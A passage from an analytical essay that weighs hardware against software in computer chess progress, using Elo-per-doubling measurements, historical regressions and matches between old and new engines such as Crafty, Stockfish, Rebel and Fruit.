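But chance cannot explain the whole difference from Houdini. Three doublings from about one million nodes per move added 250 points to Houdini 3's rating and 83 to Stockfish 8's. Even if each Stockfish result rests on only 100 games, their sum should be within about 65 points of the true value. The engines may differ in how much they gain from more nodes. The openings may also have contributed, because Hippke's sample command for running the match specifies none. Games that all begin from the usual starting position tend to be drawn, which lowers the measured gain.

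At lower levels of computing power, the rating losses per halving vary erratically: 108, 67, 53, 175, 86, 277. Hippke played 1,000 games per match in this part of the series, too many for chance to explain such large differences. By his figures, his machine searched 7.8 million nodes a second, so the copy with the least time had about half a millisecond per move. Delays of a fraction of a millisecond would have changed the handicap considerably. The overall decline agrees with the Houdini series, but the individual steps are unreliable.

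Engines with large neural networks may respond differently to added computing power. Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480 [Leela's Limit Reached]*, claimed that one of Leela's networks gained only 1 to 7 points per doubling of nodes above 400,000 per move. This was an informal forum post, and another user doubted it because Leela played badly in TCEC games even though it searched more than 800,000 nodes.

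### Speed-ups and extra cores

Stockfish's developers have measured how much small speed-ups add to its rating. In games with 10 seconds per side plus 0.1 seconds per move, running 1 per cent faster adds about 2.1 points. In games six times as long, it adds about 1.4. A 1 per cent speed-up is 0.0144 of a doubling, so these rates correspond to about 146 and 100 points per doubling.

A full doubling is worth somewhat less than these rates suggest, because each increase in time adds less than the one before. In a 1,000-game match, a copy with eight times the longer time limit led by 218 ± 16 points, or 73 per doubling. The developers also tested versions 7 to 15 in very fast games, giving each a 20 per cent time advantage. With openings that favour one side, the extra time was worth 38 points to version 7 and about 25 to version 15.

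Extra processor cores help less than the same factor in speed, because the cores search the same tree at the same time and partly repeat one another's work. Under the longer time limit, Stockfish on eight cores beat Stockfish on one core by 179 ± 14 points, compared with 218 for eight times the thinking time. The developers reported this as 82 per cent efficiency, which is a ratio of rating gains rather than speeds. At 73 points per doubling of speed, 179 points correspond to 2.46 doublings, so the eight cores were equivalent to one core running 5.5 times as fast.

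The loss depends on how long the engine thinks. In a later test, the developers found that 64 threads needed about twice as many nodes in total as a single thread to play equally well, so they were equivalent to one thread running about 32 times as fast. With fewer nodes to search, the threads wasted a larger share of them. The test fixed the number of nodes and so did not measure any slowdown of the processor when all its cores are busy, which means the gain on a real machine may be smaller.

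### Why the returns fall

An extra ply of search can improve an engine's play only if it changes the move. Programmers have tested how often this happens by searching the same positions to increasing depths and counting how often a new best move appears. Schröder (2002) did this with his engine Rebel in *The law of diminishing returns* and found that, from 16 ply onwards, a further ply changed the move in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

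Other engines changed their choice of best move far more often. Heinz describes a test by Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn in which the engine Crafty searched 347 positions. Between 9 and 14 ply, each further ply produced a new best move about 15 to 17 per cent of the time, and this rate hardly declined with depth. Heinz's own engine, DarkThought, still found new best moves about 15 per cent of the time at 16 ply. Guid and Bratko used three engines to study more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games, and found that the decline in the rate depends on how good the position is for one side and on the quality of the engine's evaluation function. Different engines and positions may therefore account for much of the disagreement. A count of changed moves also doesn't measure how much better the new moves are, and in a won position several moves may win.

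Draws can also reduce the measured gain, as they do on rating lists, because a better move often leaves a drawn position drawn. In the Houdini series, the gain fell from 136 points for the doubling from 128,000 nodes to 78 points for the doubling from about 4 million. Among decisive games alone, the favoured side's lead fell only from 268 points to 247, so almost all of the decline in the gain came from the rising share of draws. At lower node counts, the lead in decisive games had also shrunk, from 416 points at the start of the series.

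But two copies that choose the same moves will also draw more often. Researchers therefore cannot tell from match results alone whether fewer moves are improving or the improved moves are not affecting the result. They can isolate how often moves change by searching fixed positions without playing any games. To isolate the effect of draws, they would have to repeat the same doublings of computing power with both balanced and lopsided openings.

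Stockfish's time-advantage test comes close to this. The value of an extra 20 per cent of time fell between versions 7 and 15 with lopsided openings, and it also fell with a more balanced set, from 33 points to 26. This suggests that draws from balanced openings are not the whole explanation, although the test compared versions of the engine rather than amounts of computation.

### From rating points to compute

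Elo per doubling makes it possible to express a software improvement as an amount of hardware. Suppose a new engine is E points stronger than an old one on the same machine, and each doubling of playing compute is worth d points to the old engine. After k doublings the old engine has gained kd points and has 2^k times its original compute. It catches up when kd = E, so k = E/d, and the factor is

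2^(E/d)

This is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old engine's playing compute must rise for it to match the new engine. The result is very sensitive to d.

| Points per doubling (d) | Factor for a gain of 100 points | Factor for a gain of 300 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 8 |
| 70 | 2.7 | 19.5 |
| 30 | 10.1 | 1,024 |

All three values of d are realistic for some engine under some time limit. With Hippke's figure of 14 points, a gain of 100 points would equal a factor of about 140 in computation. At the top of the 95 per cent range for that match, 51 points, the factor would be 3.9. The bottom of the range is below zero, which would mean that more computation does not help the old engine, so no factor would be large enough to match the gain.

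The formula also assumes that d stays constant while the old engine catches up. If d falls, the measured gains must be added one doubling at a time. Starting from about one million nodes per move, Houdini 3 needs three more doublings, or 8 times as many nodes, to gain 250 points (93 + 79 + 78). Starting from 4,000, it needs only 1.9 times as many. The same 250-point software improvement can therefore equal an eightfold or a roughly twofold increase in hardware, depending on where the old engine starts.

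E and d should also come from the same kind of test. At 70 points per doubling, Stockfish's gain of 631 points in self-play between versions 3 and 13 gives a factor of about 520, while its gain of 379 points on the CCRL rating list gives a factor of 43. Nearly all the measurements of d described above come from self-play, which tends to widen rating gaps, so combining one of them with a gain from a rating list will usually understate the software improvement.

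A match between two copies of an engine is still the cleanest way to measure the effect of playing compute, because nothing else differs between the sides. In Laskos's games, Houdini 3 gained about 79 points against itself when it searched 4 million nodes per move instead of 2 million. The gain from a doubling may not be the same for another engine, against other opponents or in longer games. The games also cannot measure what faster computers contributed to Houdini 3's development, because both copies benefited from the same testing. Similarly, a match between two copies of a neural network engine cannot measure the contribution of training compute, because both copies had the same training.

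## Statistical studies of the historical record

For most of the history of computer chess nobody ran controlled matches, but books, tournament reports and rating lists record how strong many programs were and what machines they used. Researchers have used these records in two ways to try to estimate how much of the improvement came from hardware and how much from software. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, ran a regression of ratings on computing power over six decades. The slope of the fitted line gives the rating gain associated with more computation. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, multiplied an estimate of the Elo gained per doubling of computing power by the growth of hardware, subtracted the result from the total gain and attributed the remainder to software.

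### Ratings regressed on computing power

Neil Thompson of MIT and his colleagues studied five fields: chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Their chess data run from Alex Bernstein's 1957 program for an IBM 704 to Komodo 13.1 at the 2019 World Computer Chess Championship. Up to 2006 they used games between programs and people, gathered from chess associations, research papers, books, newspapers and enthusiasts' databases. For later years they used the championship, where programs play one another. They measured computing power in positions searched per second.

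Over the whole period, chess programs gained an average of 37.6 rating points a year. Computing power grew by 38 per cent a year, or 0.14 orders of magnitude (10^0.14 = 1.38). The line that Thompson and colleagues fitted to 31 programs is

rating = 1,078 + 242 × log10(computing power)

A tenfold increase in computing power is associated with 242 more rating points, with a standard error of 16, or 73 points per doubling. Deep Blue's designers had expected about 200 points per tenfold increase when they planned their machine. Computing power "explains" 88 per cent of the variation in ratings, in the statistical sense that the data points lie close to the fitted line. Thompson and colleagues attributed the other 12 per cent to other factors, such as algorithmic improvement that does not depend on computing power.

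For Go, each program's rating is calculated from the rank of its human opponents and the number of handicap stones it received. Little is known about the machines that ran early Go programs, so the regression starts in 1990 and has 104 observations. A tenfold increase in computing power is associated with a gain of 246 rating points, almost the same as in chess, but computing power explains only 49 per cent of the variation in Go ratings.

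The chess variables also have weaknesses. Ratings from games against people and ratings from games between programs belong to different pools, so the height of the later points relative to the earlier ones depends on the method used to join the two scales. Positions per second depends on the program as well as the hardware. Faster move-generation code raises the figure on the same hardware, and adding a slow but accurate evaluation function lowers it.

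Thompson and colleagues also fitted a version that uses the logarithm of the rating. It gives computing power an exponent of 0.05, which they compare with 0.25 to 0.4 for physical capital in national economies. The comparison is meaningless for Elo ratings because the zero of the scale is set by convention. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would lower the exponent to about 0.03.

### The tempting inference

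Computing power grew by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. Multiplying this by the slope of 242 points per order of magnitude gives 34 points a year. Programs gained 37.6 points a year, so computing power appears to account for nine tenths of the progress, close to the 88 per cent.

Prost (2012), in *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society*, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. He cites ratings that rose almost linearly from about 1500 in the mid-1960s to about 3200 in 2011, or about 37 points a year. He combines them with the gain of 200 points per ply measured on Belle and calls the linear rise a corollary of Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer power. If one more ply takes six times the computation and computers double in speed every two years, a program gains a ply about every five years. That is a gain of 39 points a year, close to the 37 in the ratings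 he cites.

David Levy and Monty Newborn matched the rating gains of 1978 to 1989 to the extra plies that hardware allowed, at 200 points per ply. Grace objected that their calculation would require roughly zero software progress in those eleven years, which she found implausible. On CCRL's list, where hardware is held equal, she found that the best engine of 2013 was 256 points above the best of early 2006. The straight-line rise in ratings is also hard to explain by hardware alone. In matches between copies of one engine, later doublings of computing power add fewer points than earlier ones, so steady doublings should have produced a curve that flattens.

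A deeper problem is that the regression would have given nearly the same results if computing power had no effect. If better software alone had raised ratings by exactly 37.6 points a year, while computers happened to get faster over the same years, a program's rating would be a linear function of its year. Thompson and colleagues also regressed computing power on the calendar year, using 43 programs, and the year explained 88 per cent of the variation in computing power. In this hypothetical case, computing power would therefore explain 88 per cent of the variation in ratings too. The same figures also give the slope, since a tenfold increase in computing power goes with a date about 0.88/0.14 = 6.3 years later, which at 37.6 points a year makes 236 points.

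| | Share of variation explained | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Reported regression | 88% | 242 |
| Imaginary history in which computing power has no effect | 88% | about 236 |

In reality, computing power does have an effect, as the time-handicap matches show. But the fitted line cannot be used to distinguish the imaginary history from one in which hardware produced nearly all the gains, or from one in between, because its slope includes the effect of whatever improved alongside the machines. Suppose a tenfold increase in computing power takes 6.3 years and is worth 121 points, while better software adds 19 points every year. The slope is then 121 + 6.3 × 19, or about 241 points per tenfold increase.

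The share of variation that a factor explains also does not measure how much of the gain it caused, because it depends on how widely each factor varied among the programs in the sample and how closely the factors moved together. In Go, computing power grew by 0.29 orders of magnitude a year. At 246 points per order of magnitude, that accounts for 71 points of a yearly gain of 84, or 85 per cent, yet computing power explains only 49 per cent of the variation. (The 84 points are an average since the 1970s, so the periods do not quite match.) If both percentages were read as the contribution of hardware, one regression would give two different answers. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge the point in an appendix on protein folding, where computing power explained 77 to 97 per cent of the variation in one project's results. They call this unsurprising because nothing else was changing.

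### Two predictors that rise together

The usual remedy is to add software quality to the regression, so that the slope for computing power is estimated with it held fixed. Every available measure of software quality is derived from ratings, but the calendar year could stand in for it. None of the paper's regressions of chess ratings on computing power includes the year. For oil exploration, Thompson and colleagues did remove the time trend, because wells get harder to find as companies exhaust the easy sites.

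Adding the year would make the chess estimate fairer but much less precise. When two predictors rise together, only the occasions on which they part company carry information about their separate effects: a program on an unusually slow machine for its date, or an unusually fast one. The variance of the estimated slope is

σ² / (n × s² × (1 − ρ²))

where n is the number of observations, s² the variance of computing power, σ² the scatter around the fitted values, and ρ the correlation between the two predictors. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, express this as a rule: a correlation of ρ multiplies the effective sample size by 1 − ρ². In one of their examples, 67 yearly observations are worth about 3.

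For chess, ρ² is 0.88, from the regression of computing power on year, so 1 − ρ² is 0.12. The 31 programs would then provide about as much information as 3.7 independent observations. If the scatter stayed the same, the standard error would grow by a factor of 1/√0.12, from 16 points to about 46. That would be too large to distinguish a hardware share of one half from a share of three quarters.

Thompson and colleagues ran one check that removes most of a steady trend. They subtracted each observation from the next (first differences) and regressed the changes in rating on the changes in computing power. A constant yearly gain from software then appears mainly in the intercept. The slope for chess fell from 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power to 93, with a standard error of 55, so the 95 per cent range runs from about −17 to 203. Changes in computing power explained 3 per cent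 of the variation in rating changes. Taken at face value, the lower slope would mean that hardware contributed 13 of the 37.6 points gained per year, about a third.

That figure deserves little weight either. The check uses 82 differences, although the main regression has only 31 programs. The differences have a scatter of 1,767 points, about three quarters of chess programs' total gain between 1957 and 2019, which is hard to reconcile with differences between successive entries in an orderly series. Thompson and colleagues also point out that first differences capture only immediate effects, while programmers may need years to exploit a new machine. In Go the slope changed much less, falling from 246 to 209 with a standard error of 37.

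First differences do not help, however, when hardware and software jump at the same time, as they did in Go. In 2006, programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which judges moves by playing out many games from a position. MoGo's developers adapted their program to this method and by 2008 were running it on supercomputers. The method benefits more than most from extra computation, so the new algorithm was a reason to use the larger machine, but a regression attributes the whole jump to the hardware.

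Thompson and colleagues partly intend this. In their conclusion, they attribute at least half of all improvement to computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". Manso Araujo (2021) is more explicit in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, the undergraduate thesis that presents the chess and Go work. He counts as computing power any gain in productivity that depends on having more of it, such as the gain from a less efficient algorithm that plays better once the machine is fast enough. Counting such adaptations as hardware gains is defensible, but it does not show how much stronger programs would have become on faster machines with their old code. The regression also cannot separate these dependent improvements from software improvements that would have helped on any machine.

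Thompson and colleagues grant that correlated time series are normally a poor basis for a causal claim, so they rely on experiments within each field, such as weather forecasters' tests of whether a longer calculation gives a better forecast. In chess, matches between copies of one engine show that computation raises playing strength. But the claim about shares depends on the size of the effect, and the 242-point figure comes from the regression. Thompson and colleagues also argue that owners would not have paid ever more for larger machines if the machines did not help. This too shows that hardware mattered, but not how much. They concede that chess is an exception to this pattern of spending. The cost of chess machines peaked with Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997 and then fell, while ratings kept rising.

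### Grace's residual method

Grace wrote her survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI. Besides chess and Go, the survey covers logic solvers, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, industrial optimisation and machine learning. For games she had no single data set that recorded both ratings and hardware, so she estimated the hardware's contribution separately and subtracted it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) say this procedure attributes to software all Elo improvement that Moore's law does not explain. They add that the estimates require substantial judgement.

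For chess, Grace put the total gain at around 50 points a year over four decades. The top rating on the Swedish list rose at that rate from 1985 to 2007, and a 1994 article had calculated a gain of about 40 points a year since 1960. Her evidence on the Elo gained per doubling of speed was much less consistent. Levy and Newborn's figures imply 77 points per doubling, since they have each extra ply adding 200 points and requiring six times the speed.

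The change of machine on the Swedish list in 2008 suggested a far lower value for a doubling of processor speed. The average program gained 120 points when the speed doubled, the number of cores quadrupled and the operating system went from 32 to 64 bits. From ratings of one engine family on CCRL's list, Grace estimated 30 to 60 points for each doubling of the cores and about 30 for the operating system. Together these changes would account for 90 to 150 points, which leaves at most 30 of the 120 for the doubled speed. A rule of thumb on chess forums put the gain from doubling the speed at 60 points. Grace called the estimates very noisy, but consistent with hardware having produced about half of the progress.

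In Go, she found that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is one step in the handicap given to a weaker player. One of her series came from the Ing Cup, whose winning program played strong young players for prizes at shrinking handicaps. The record handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, but did not change over another three years. To estimate the value of hardware, she used experiments in which Go programs played with increasing amounts of computation. Each doubling added roughly 100 rating points in the middle of the range, and less further up. If a stone is worth about 100 points and hardware doubles every two years, hardware supplies half a stone a year, again half the total improvement.

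The inputs for Go do not match well. One of the experiments used a 9×9 board, while the Ing challenges used the full 19×19 board. Grace had no figures for the machines in those challenges. Her later ratings came from an internet server where programmers could use any hardware and tended to use better machines for more important tournaments.

Overall, she concluded that algorithmic gains had been 50 to 100 per cent as large as hardware gains in many of the areas she studied, or between a third and a half of the total. She advised treating these estimates as optimistic, because people tend to report on problems where progress has been fast, and because a quality that is easy to measure may improve faster than others.

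### How errors reach the software share

In symbols, if ratings rise by T points a year, hardware doubles h times a year and each doubling adds d points, the method gives software

S = T − h × d

The calculation cannot reveal a mistake in d, because the researcher never observes S. The next table applies the formula to Grace's 50 points a year, with one hardware doubling every two years (h = 0.5).

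| Assumed points per doubling | Hardware's points per year | Left for software | Software gain relative to hardware gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 35 | 233% |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| 67 | 33 | 17 | 50% |
| 77 | 39 | 11 | 29% |
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 0% |

An error of 10 points in d shifts 5 points a year between hardware and software, a tenth of the total. Grace's range of 50 to 100 per cent corresponds, for chess, to values of d between 50 and 67. Her sources gave values from about zero to 77, and Houdini 3's gains against itself ranged from 303 points down to 78. On the evidence she had, software could have contributed anything from about a fifth of the progress in chess to nearly all of it. The data are consistent with her answer of one half, but also with the rest of that range.

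Rating gaps tend to be wider in self-play than on a rating list, so values of d from self-play probably overstate hardware's contribution. If a doubling measured at 100 points in self-play were worth 60 on the list, software's share would rise from zero to 40 per cent.

The formula's result also depends on the assumed growth rate of hardware. If hardware doubles every 18 months instead of every two years, at 50 points per doubling, software's part of the chess gain drops from 25 points a year to 17. The problem is worse in Go. Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power behind Go programs had nearly doubled every year since 1990, as developers moved to clusters and specialised chips. At 100 points per doubling, that alone would have added 96 points a year, more than the 84 that programs gained. The formula therefore gives software a negative contribution in a period that includes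 Monte Carlo tree search and AlphaGo, the neural-network program that beat Lee Sedol. A constant 100 points per doubling must be too high over so large an increase in computing power, but no one had measured the right value.

Even with perfect inputs, the remainder would combine the effects of better algorithms with those of better opening libraries, tuned weights and faster code, along with every error in the ratings. Gains that need both a new program and a new machine count as software if the researcher measures d with an old program, and as hardware if the researcher measures it with a modern one.

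At the end of her survey, Grace proposed running old programs on modern machines to separate the contributions of hardware and software. Estimates from such matches put software's share of the gains far above the 12 per cent left over by the regression.

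## Old and new programs on each other's hardware

Testers can try Grace's idea in both directions, by running the old program on a new machine and the new program on an old one. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a design for this comparison in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version. He divided chess progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He wanted to know how quickly programs improve when people put more work into them, so he needed to separate adaptation from improvements that would have helped on any machine.

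### Two matches at two levels of play

In one match, the old engine plays on a typical machine of its own time, and the tester cuts the new engine's computation until the two play equally well. In the other, the new engine plays on a typical modern machine, and the tester raises the old engine's computation until it catches up. Christiano illustrated this with invented results, in which the new engine needs only 1 per cent of the old machine's computation and the old engine needs 10,000 times the new machine's. In that example, better software has cut the computation needed by a factor of 100 at the old level of play and 10,000 at the new level. The additional factor of 100 at the new level is adaptation to hardware, meaning gains that appear only at the larger amounts of compute for which newer programs were designed.

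If rating is plotted against computation, with each step along the horizontal axis a doubling, each match measures the horizontal distance between the two engines' curves. The matches measure it at different ratings, and the distance may grow simply because the curves flatten. For Houdini 3, a software gain of 250 points is equivalent to searching about twice as many nodes when starting from 4,000 per move, but eight times as many when starting from one million. Christiano's method would count the difference, a factor of about 4, as adaptation, although the gain is worth 250 points in both cases. By contrast, a change that makes the program ten times as fast is worth a factor of 10 at both starting points, so the method would find no adaptation, although the change adds fewer points at one million nodes.

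Christiano also wanted the engines in the match at the old machine's level to have only as much memory as that machine had. He was unsure how much memory to allow at higher levels, but suggested it might grow in proportion to compute. He wanted to exclude endgame tables, opening books and learned evaluations that took more computing to produce than the old engine's developers could have afforded. He also asked for a third engine as a check on the direct matches. For the match at the old level, he would accept whichever modern engine works best on a tiny computer. He still expected that match to understate what programmers could achieve, because few of them still work on such machines.

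The comparisons that people have made each cover part of this design.

### Crafty in 1995 and 2010

Robert Hyatt compared two versions of his own program, Crafty, more than a decade before Christiano's post. Writing as bob in *Final results*, he tested version 10.18 (1995) and version 23.4 (2010) with the same hardware, opponents, starting positions and time limits. Each version played two runs of 30,000 games. The old version was rated 2491 and 2490 and the new version 2851 and 2848, so software had added about 360 points in 15 years.

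Hyatt estimated that faster hardware had added about 800 points. Crafty searched 20,000 nodes a second on a 90 MHz Pentium in 1995, and the same version reached 30 million on a six-core Intel i7. By his rule of thumb, six cores are equivalent to only 4.5 separate processors, which left a speed-up of about 1,100, or roughly ten doublings. He then halved the old version's thinking time, which lowered its rating by 76 points, and halved it again, which lowered it by almost 90 more. He took a rough average of 80 points per doubling and multiplied it by ten.

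Hyatt concluded that two thirds of Crafty's progress came from hardware. He doubted both figures, 360 and 800, but expected the ratio between them to hold. In *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, VandeWettering (2014) wrote that he had expected programmers' ideas to account for more of the progress, but decided after reading Hyatt's results that his intuition was probably wrong.

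The 360 points for software have small error margins, but the 800 for hardware are extrapolated from two measured halvings to ten. If each further halving lowered the rating by 12 points more than the one before, as the second did, ten would lower it by about 1,300 points. At the 60 points per halving that other forum members preferred, the loss would be 600. Software's share of the total would be 22 per cent in the first case and 38 per cent in the second.

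A single program may also improve more slowly than the field. Two versions of Crafty came third and fourth in the 1996 world microcomputer championship, but by 2010 Crafty was about 300 points behind the leader, Rybka, on rating lists. In *Crafty tests show that Software has advanced more*, a forum member who signed as Don therefore added 300 points to an interim result of 377 and asked how much faster a computer would have to be to supply all 677. At 60 points per doubling of speed, it would have to be about 2,500 times faster. Hyatt's estimate of the hardware speed-up at that stage was 1,500 times, so Don concluded that software had contributed more. At Hyatt's own figure of 80 points per doubling, a speed-up of only about 350 times would be enough, which would make hardware the larger contributor.

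They also disagreed about the speed-up. Don had measured a factor of about 100 for the program Rebel on one processor, or 800 with eight. He suspected that Crafty benefited unusually from new machines because it stores the chessboard in 64-bit numbers, which the PCs of 1995 had to process in two halves. Hyatt replied that he had designed it to run well on the older chips. Don also objected that computers faster than a Pentium had been on sale in 1995. Hyatt answered that one could then choose a Cray supercomputer and find no hardware progress at all, whereas nearly everyone in computer chess had used Intel PCs in 1995 and still did. The speed-up, and therefore the split between hardware and software gains, depends on the program and on which machines the tester considers typical.

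Few comparisons have used a real old machine. Uri Blass cited two of the Swedish association's matches in the forum thread *Hardware vs Software*. Rybka 3, running on a single 1.2 GHz processor, beat Deep Shredder 11 by 20–19 and drew 20–20 with Zappa Mexico II, both of which had four cores at 2.4 GHz. Both opponents were stronger than Fruit, the leading single-processor program of 2005, and Blass concluded that three years of software work had been worth more than a tenfold gain in hardware. If 40 per cent of the 79 games were draws, the margin of error is about 60 rating points either way, roughly the gain from one doubling of hardware speed.

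### Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13

Michael Hippke studied Christiano's question using Stockfish 3, from 2013, and Stockfish 13, from 2021. For each year he chose a good processor that cost less than $1,000. Using all its cores, the 2013 chip searched 10 million nodes a second and the 2021 chip 78 million, about 8 times as many. In games of 30 seconds or less, Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13. Eight times as much computation raised its rating by 189 points.

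Hippke gave the factor of 32 an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. His sample command plays 100 rounds. If half of 100 games are draws, the margin of error is about 49 rating points, or a factor of 1.6 either way at 70 points per doubling. A range as narrow as his would require many such matches.

He then divided the 189 points by the rating gap between the versions, which is 379 on the CCRL list and 631 in Stockfish's self-play tests, and credited hardware with 30 to 50 per cent of the progress. But both gaps come from games on equal hardware, so they measure only the software gain. The total gain from the old program on the old chip to the new program on the new chip also includes the 189 points from faster hardware. If the two gains simply add up, the total with the CCRL gap is 189 + 379 = 568 points, and hardware's share is a third. With the self-play gap, hardware's share is 23 per cent.

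The factor of 32 gives a similar answer without the rating list. It equals five doublings, and the faster chip supplies three more, so hardware accounts for three of the eight doublings, or 38 per cent. However, the two sets of numbers do not fit together perfectly. If three doublings add 189 points and five close a gap of 379, the last two must add 190, although later doublings normally add less. The mismatch may come from combining results from Hippke's short games with a gap from a rating list.

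Hippke also tried the comparison in the other direction. He let Stockfish 3 search 10 million nodes per move and found that Stockfish 13 needed only 375,000 to play evenly with it, a factor of 27. He played only 10 games at this setting, so the closeness of 27 to 32 is weak evidence that Stockfish's gains owed little to adaptation. With 60 per cent draws, the true gap between the sides could be almost 150 points either way. At 100 points per doubling, the factor could lie between about 10 and 75. The design also requires one match at the level of the 2013 chip and the other at the level of the 2021 chip, and he had not set them that way.

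### Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13

Hippke ran a match between Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13, which are about 25 years apart. Rebel drew 18 of the 1,911 games and won none. He subtracted the resulting gap of 941 points from Stockfish's CCRL rating of 3630, which puts Rebel at 2689 on a modern machine. Rebel's rating on the Swedish list in 1996, on a 90 MHz Pentium, was 2415. He attributed the difference of 274 points to hardware, which is 23 per cent of the total advance of 1,215 points and leaves 77 per cent for software.

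He also looked for the point at which the two programs are equal. On the same computer, Rebel with 21 seconds per move played about evenly with Stockfish with 0.026 seconds, a factor of 800. By his estimate the modern machine gave Rebel 200 times the computation it had on the Pentium. When two factors multiply, their logarithms add, so software's share is

log 800 / (log 800 + log 200) = 2.90 / (2.90 + 2.30) = 56%

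Software thus accounts for 77 per cent of the progress measured in rating points and 56 per cent measured in doublings of compute. The shares differ because a doubling adds more points to a weak program than to a strong one. The next table shows the shares in both units for the three comparisons. Crafty's shares are the same in both units because Hyatt assumed a constant 80 points per doubling.

| Comparison | Points from hardware | Points from software | Software's share of points | Software's share of doublings |
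|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty, 1995 to 2010 | 800 | 360 | 31% | 31% |
| Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13 | 189 | 379 | 67% | 63% |
| Rebel 6 to Stockfish 13 | 274 | 941 | 77% | 56% |

Hippke attributed the low hardware share for Rebel to diminishing returns. He argued that computers matter less over longer periods because each further doubling adds less, and he put hardware's share at about 50 per cent over 10 years and 22 per cent over 25. If the 189 points for Stockfish are divided by the whole advance, the shares become 33 and 23 per cent, and most of that decline disappears.

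The 274 points are the least reliable number in the table because they are the difference between ratings from two lists, and the Swedish association later lowered its scale by 100 points. With that correction, hardware accounts for 374 of 1,315 points, or 28 per cent. Rebel also had only about 2.1 seconds per move in the modern match, compared with 180 in the Swedish tests. The server ran Stockfish at 1.5 million nodes a second on each core. A 75 MHz Pentium ran Stockfish 8 at 6,200, according to benchmarks in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, so one modern core is roughly 200 times as fast as the 90 MHz Pentium. Because Rebel had so much less time, it did only about twice as much work per move in the modern match as in Sweden.

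Hippke calculated a 200-fold increase in work per move by assuming that Rebel searched 90,000 nodes per move on the Pentium. Over 180 seconds that is 500 nodes a second, while Crafty searched 20,000 a second on the same type of processor. The factor of 200 is therefore reasonable for the speed of the machines, but the 274 points do not measure the effect of that speed-up. At 60 to 80 points per doubling, a 200-fold speed-up would add 460 to 610 points, and hardware's share would be 33 to 39 per cent.

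These problems affect the factor of 800 less, since it compares thinking times on one computer. Hippke called the match approximate and did not say how many games he played. If the figure is right, Stockfish needs only 1/800 of the modern machine's computation to equal Rebel running on that machine. The Pentium provides 1/200, four times as much, so Stockfish on the Pentium would beat Rebel on the modern machine. This assumes that Stockfish slows down on the Pentium by the same factor as other programs. Stockfish 13 has a neural network, which runs quickly on current processors because they can do many small multiplications at once, which the Pentium cannot do. An extra slowdown by a factor of 4 would eliminate Stockfish's advantage.

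### Why the level of play matters

Christiano used graphs that Hippke had prepared to compare Fritz, which won the 1995 world championship, with Stockfish 8, from 2016. He estimated that a team with the modern program could have won the championship while spending 50 times less on compute than the winner, and that a team with modern hardware could have spent over 1,000 times less. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for at most 36 per cent of the combined gain. Christiano added that software contributes more than hardware for someone who wants to play at the level of 2015, because no practical amount of computing would bring the old program to that level.

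A match that Roman Zhukov described in the thread *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* (2020) supports the second part of his answer. He let Fruit 2.1, from 2005, search an average of 275 million nodes per move. Its opponent, a Stockfish version from April 2020 that did not yet have a neural network, searched 187,000. Fruit spent 157 seconds on a typical move and Stockfish about a tenth of a second. Stockfish won 52 games, drew 37 and lost 11, a lead of 151 rating points (95 per cent range about 100 to 210). At this level of play, 15 years of software progress were worth more than a 1,000-fold increase in thinking time.

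That is at least 20 times the factor Christiano gave for a longer period. Stockfish also improved between 2016 and 2020, and Fritz and Fruit are different programs, but the level of play probably explains much of the difference. Fritz ran on a small machine, where a few doublings of computing power would have helped it a great deal. Fruit was already searching hundreds of millions of nodes, where further doublings add little, so it needed an enormous increase to gain a given number of points.

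Programmers on the Talkchess forum discussed Zhukov's match again in *The future of computer chess* (October 2025). Ronald de Man, who posts there as syzygy, considered the match decisive evidence of software progress because he estimated that single-core speed had increased less than tenfold between 2005 and 2020. Christopher Whittington thought most of the progress had depended on hardware, because programmers could not have developed or used the newer methods without more speed and memory.

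Their disagreement depends on what adaptation means. A new program may be better only if it has a large machine. In this match, though, Stockfish did not need one to play well. It beat Fruit with so few nodes that, by Hippke's benchmark for Stockfish 8, a 500 MHz Pentium III from 1999 could have searched them in about a second and a half. The factor of 1,000 here reflects how little Fruit could do with extra computation.

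John Kominek published a wider comparison in the same thread in November 2025. He played five versions of Stockfish at fixed node counts, doubling the count each time, and placed the results on a common scale. For each version he recorded the largest gain from a single doubling.

| Stockfish version | Largest gain from one doubling of nodes |
|---|---|
| 1.31 | 100 |
| 2.11 | 119 |
| 5 | 150 |
| 11 | 229 |
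| 16 | 319 |

The largest gain tripled between the oldest version and the newest, so at some node counts a faster machine helps the newer program more. But version 16's largest gain came at very low node counts, and Kominek found that ratings level off near 4000 with his openings. Newer versions therefore gain rating quickly at first and then have less left to gain. Stockfish's developers had already seen the flatter part of the curve when 20 per cent more time helped version 15 less than version 7. New software can thus make faster hardware more or less useful, depending on how many nodes the programs search.

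Kominek's results also limit how much of Stockfish's progress can be adaptation to large machines. At 65,536 nodes per move, he judged version 16's lead over version 1.31 to be much larger than the old version's gain from more nodes. The 75 MHz Pentium in Hippke's benchmarks would need about 11 seconds to search that many nodes with Stockfish 8. Kominek warned that a fixed node count prevents an engine from saving time for difficult moves, and that the work done per node had changed by a factor of about 2 between versions. A factor of 2 is too small to explain a lead of that size.

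A simple formula shows how the balance could shift from hardware to software over time. Let computing power grow exponentially, so that its logarithm equals the time t in some unit, and let the rating be the logarithm of that logarithm plus a steady contribution from software:

rating = ln(t) + t

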